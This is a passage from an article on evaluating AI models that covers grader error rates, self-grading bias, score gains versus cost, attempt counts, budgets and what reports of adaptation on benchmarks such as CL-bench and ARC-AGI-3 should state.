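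measured score = p · s + (1 − p) · f

Suppose a grader marks 90% of correct answers as correct (s = 0.9) and 5% of wrong answers as correct (f = 0.05). A true score of 40% is then measured as 36% + 3%, or 39%, and a true score of 60% is measured as 56%. A real gain of 20 points therefore appears as 17.

Two graders can agree on most answers even when one of them makes serious errors. The models in CL-bench's launch results solved only 17.2% of the tasks on average, so a grader that rejected every answer would agree with a perfect grader about 83% of the time. The agreement between GPT-5.1 and two other graders was just over 90%, only about 7 points higher. Researchers should report s and f separately, using answers that people have checked.

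A grader's error rate can also differ between the models it grades. GPT-5.1, which graded its own answers, scored 23.7% on CL-bench, against 21.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. If both had really solved 21.1%, GPT-5.1's whole lead would appear if the grader wrongly accepted 3.3% of GPT-5.1's failures and none of Claude's (0.789 × 0.033 ≈ 0.026). Nobody has shown that this happened, but checking only 100 gradings can't rule it out. A grader unrelated to either model would be a better safeguard.

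### Final score, gain and efficiency

Even with perfect grading, two reasonable measures can rank the same models differently. Suppose a shop tests two models on customer messages, first without examples in the prompt and then with them. Model A's score rises from 40% to 60%, and model B's from 70% to 80%. B has the higher final score, but A has the larger gain. Their normalised gains (the share of the possible improvement that each achieved) are equal, since 20/60 and 10/30 are both a third.

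Further measurements, also invented, make the choice harder:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final score | 60% | 80% | B |
| Gain | 20 points | 10 points | A |
| Normalised gain | 33% | 33% | Equal |
| Examples used to achieve the gain | 40 | 5 | B |
| Customer records opened per message | 3 | 6 | A |
| Model cost per message | 2p | 6p | A |
| Model cost per correct answer | 3.3p | 7.5p | A |
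| Total cost per message if each error costs 50p | 22p | 16p | B |

The last row adds the cost of correcting mistakes, which is 0.4 × 50p for A and 0.2 × 50p for B. The shop should probably choose B, because its total cost is lower. A researcher studying adaptation would care more about the gain and the number of examples, but those two measures give opposite rankings of A and B.

A gains half a point per example and B gains two, but these ratios depend on how many examples the test uses, because the first few often help most. Counting how many examples each model needs to reach the same score would be a better comparison, but that is impossible here because B starts above A's final score.

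Grading errors can also break a tie in normalised gain. With the imperfect grader from above, A would appear to rise from 39% to 56% and B from 64.5% to 73%. Their normalised gains would be 28% and 24%, so A would seem to adapt better. This happens because the grader accepts only 90% of correct answers, which lowers the maximum possible score below 100%, and B is closer to that maximum.

Cost comparisons with people depend heavily on what the researcher counts. ARC Prize's Opus 4.8 announcement lists 55 semi-private games, so Astra's $18,817 run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. It also estimates that the energy a player's brain uses during a game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. Comparing that figure with Astra's retail price would be misleading, since the price also covers hardware, staff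 and profit. Payment for a person's time is closer to a market price, and by that measure people still cost much less than Astra.

### What a report of adaptation must state

For others to interpret a score as evidence of adaptation, they need to know six things about the test. For Astra's 99.9%, these are:

| What to state | Astra's 99.9% |
| --- | --- |
| Starting score | Not part of the benchmark's measure |
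| Information supplied | Screens and legal actions, without rules or goals |
| Memory | Notes, preserved reasoning and compacted history |
| Attempts | One run at each of six effort levels, with the best as the headline |
| Budget | $18,817 at retail prices, with high reasoning effort |
| Human comparison | For each level, the median first-time player among those who completed it |

The biggest gap is the lack of a starting score, without which readers can't tell how much of Astra's performance came from learning during the games and how much from skills it already had. ARC Prize could find out by deleting the model's notes and context after each level, the test suggested in the previous section.

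The number of attempts alone can change a ranking. If model A has an independent 60% chance of solving any problem on each try, it has an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) of solving it at least once in two tries, which is higher than model B's 80% on a single try. Choosing the best of several settings gives a similar but smaller advantage. It added little to Astra's adapter score, since all six runs scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, but it would have mattered much more under the Standard harness.

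A report of a run's budget should give both the limits on the run and its final cost. ARC Prize's policy limits semi-private runs to $10,000, yet every Astra run in its table cost more than $17,000, so a reader who knew only the policy would badly underestimate the cost. Frieder describes the limits on an ARC-AGI-3 entry more usefully, as nine hours on one specified graphics processor. Frieder also states that one submission switched to weights trained with reinforcement learning after six hours, which a reader could not tell from a single score.

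Developers should also say what changed when they revise a published figure. TNW reports that OpenAI altered five benchmark results in its launch post for Astra after publication. The model's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that the accompanying documentation didn't give the number of test items. Without that number, readers couldn't judge whether chance might explain the change, because the standard error at a rate of 4.2% would be 0.9 percentage points with 500 items but 0.3 with 5,000.

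Researchers should publish the completion rate and the range of scores alongside the human baseline. When only two of 14 people finished, doing better than the median finisher is very different from doing better than the median person who tried.
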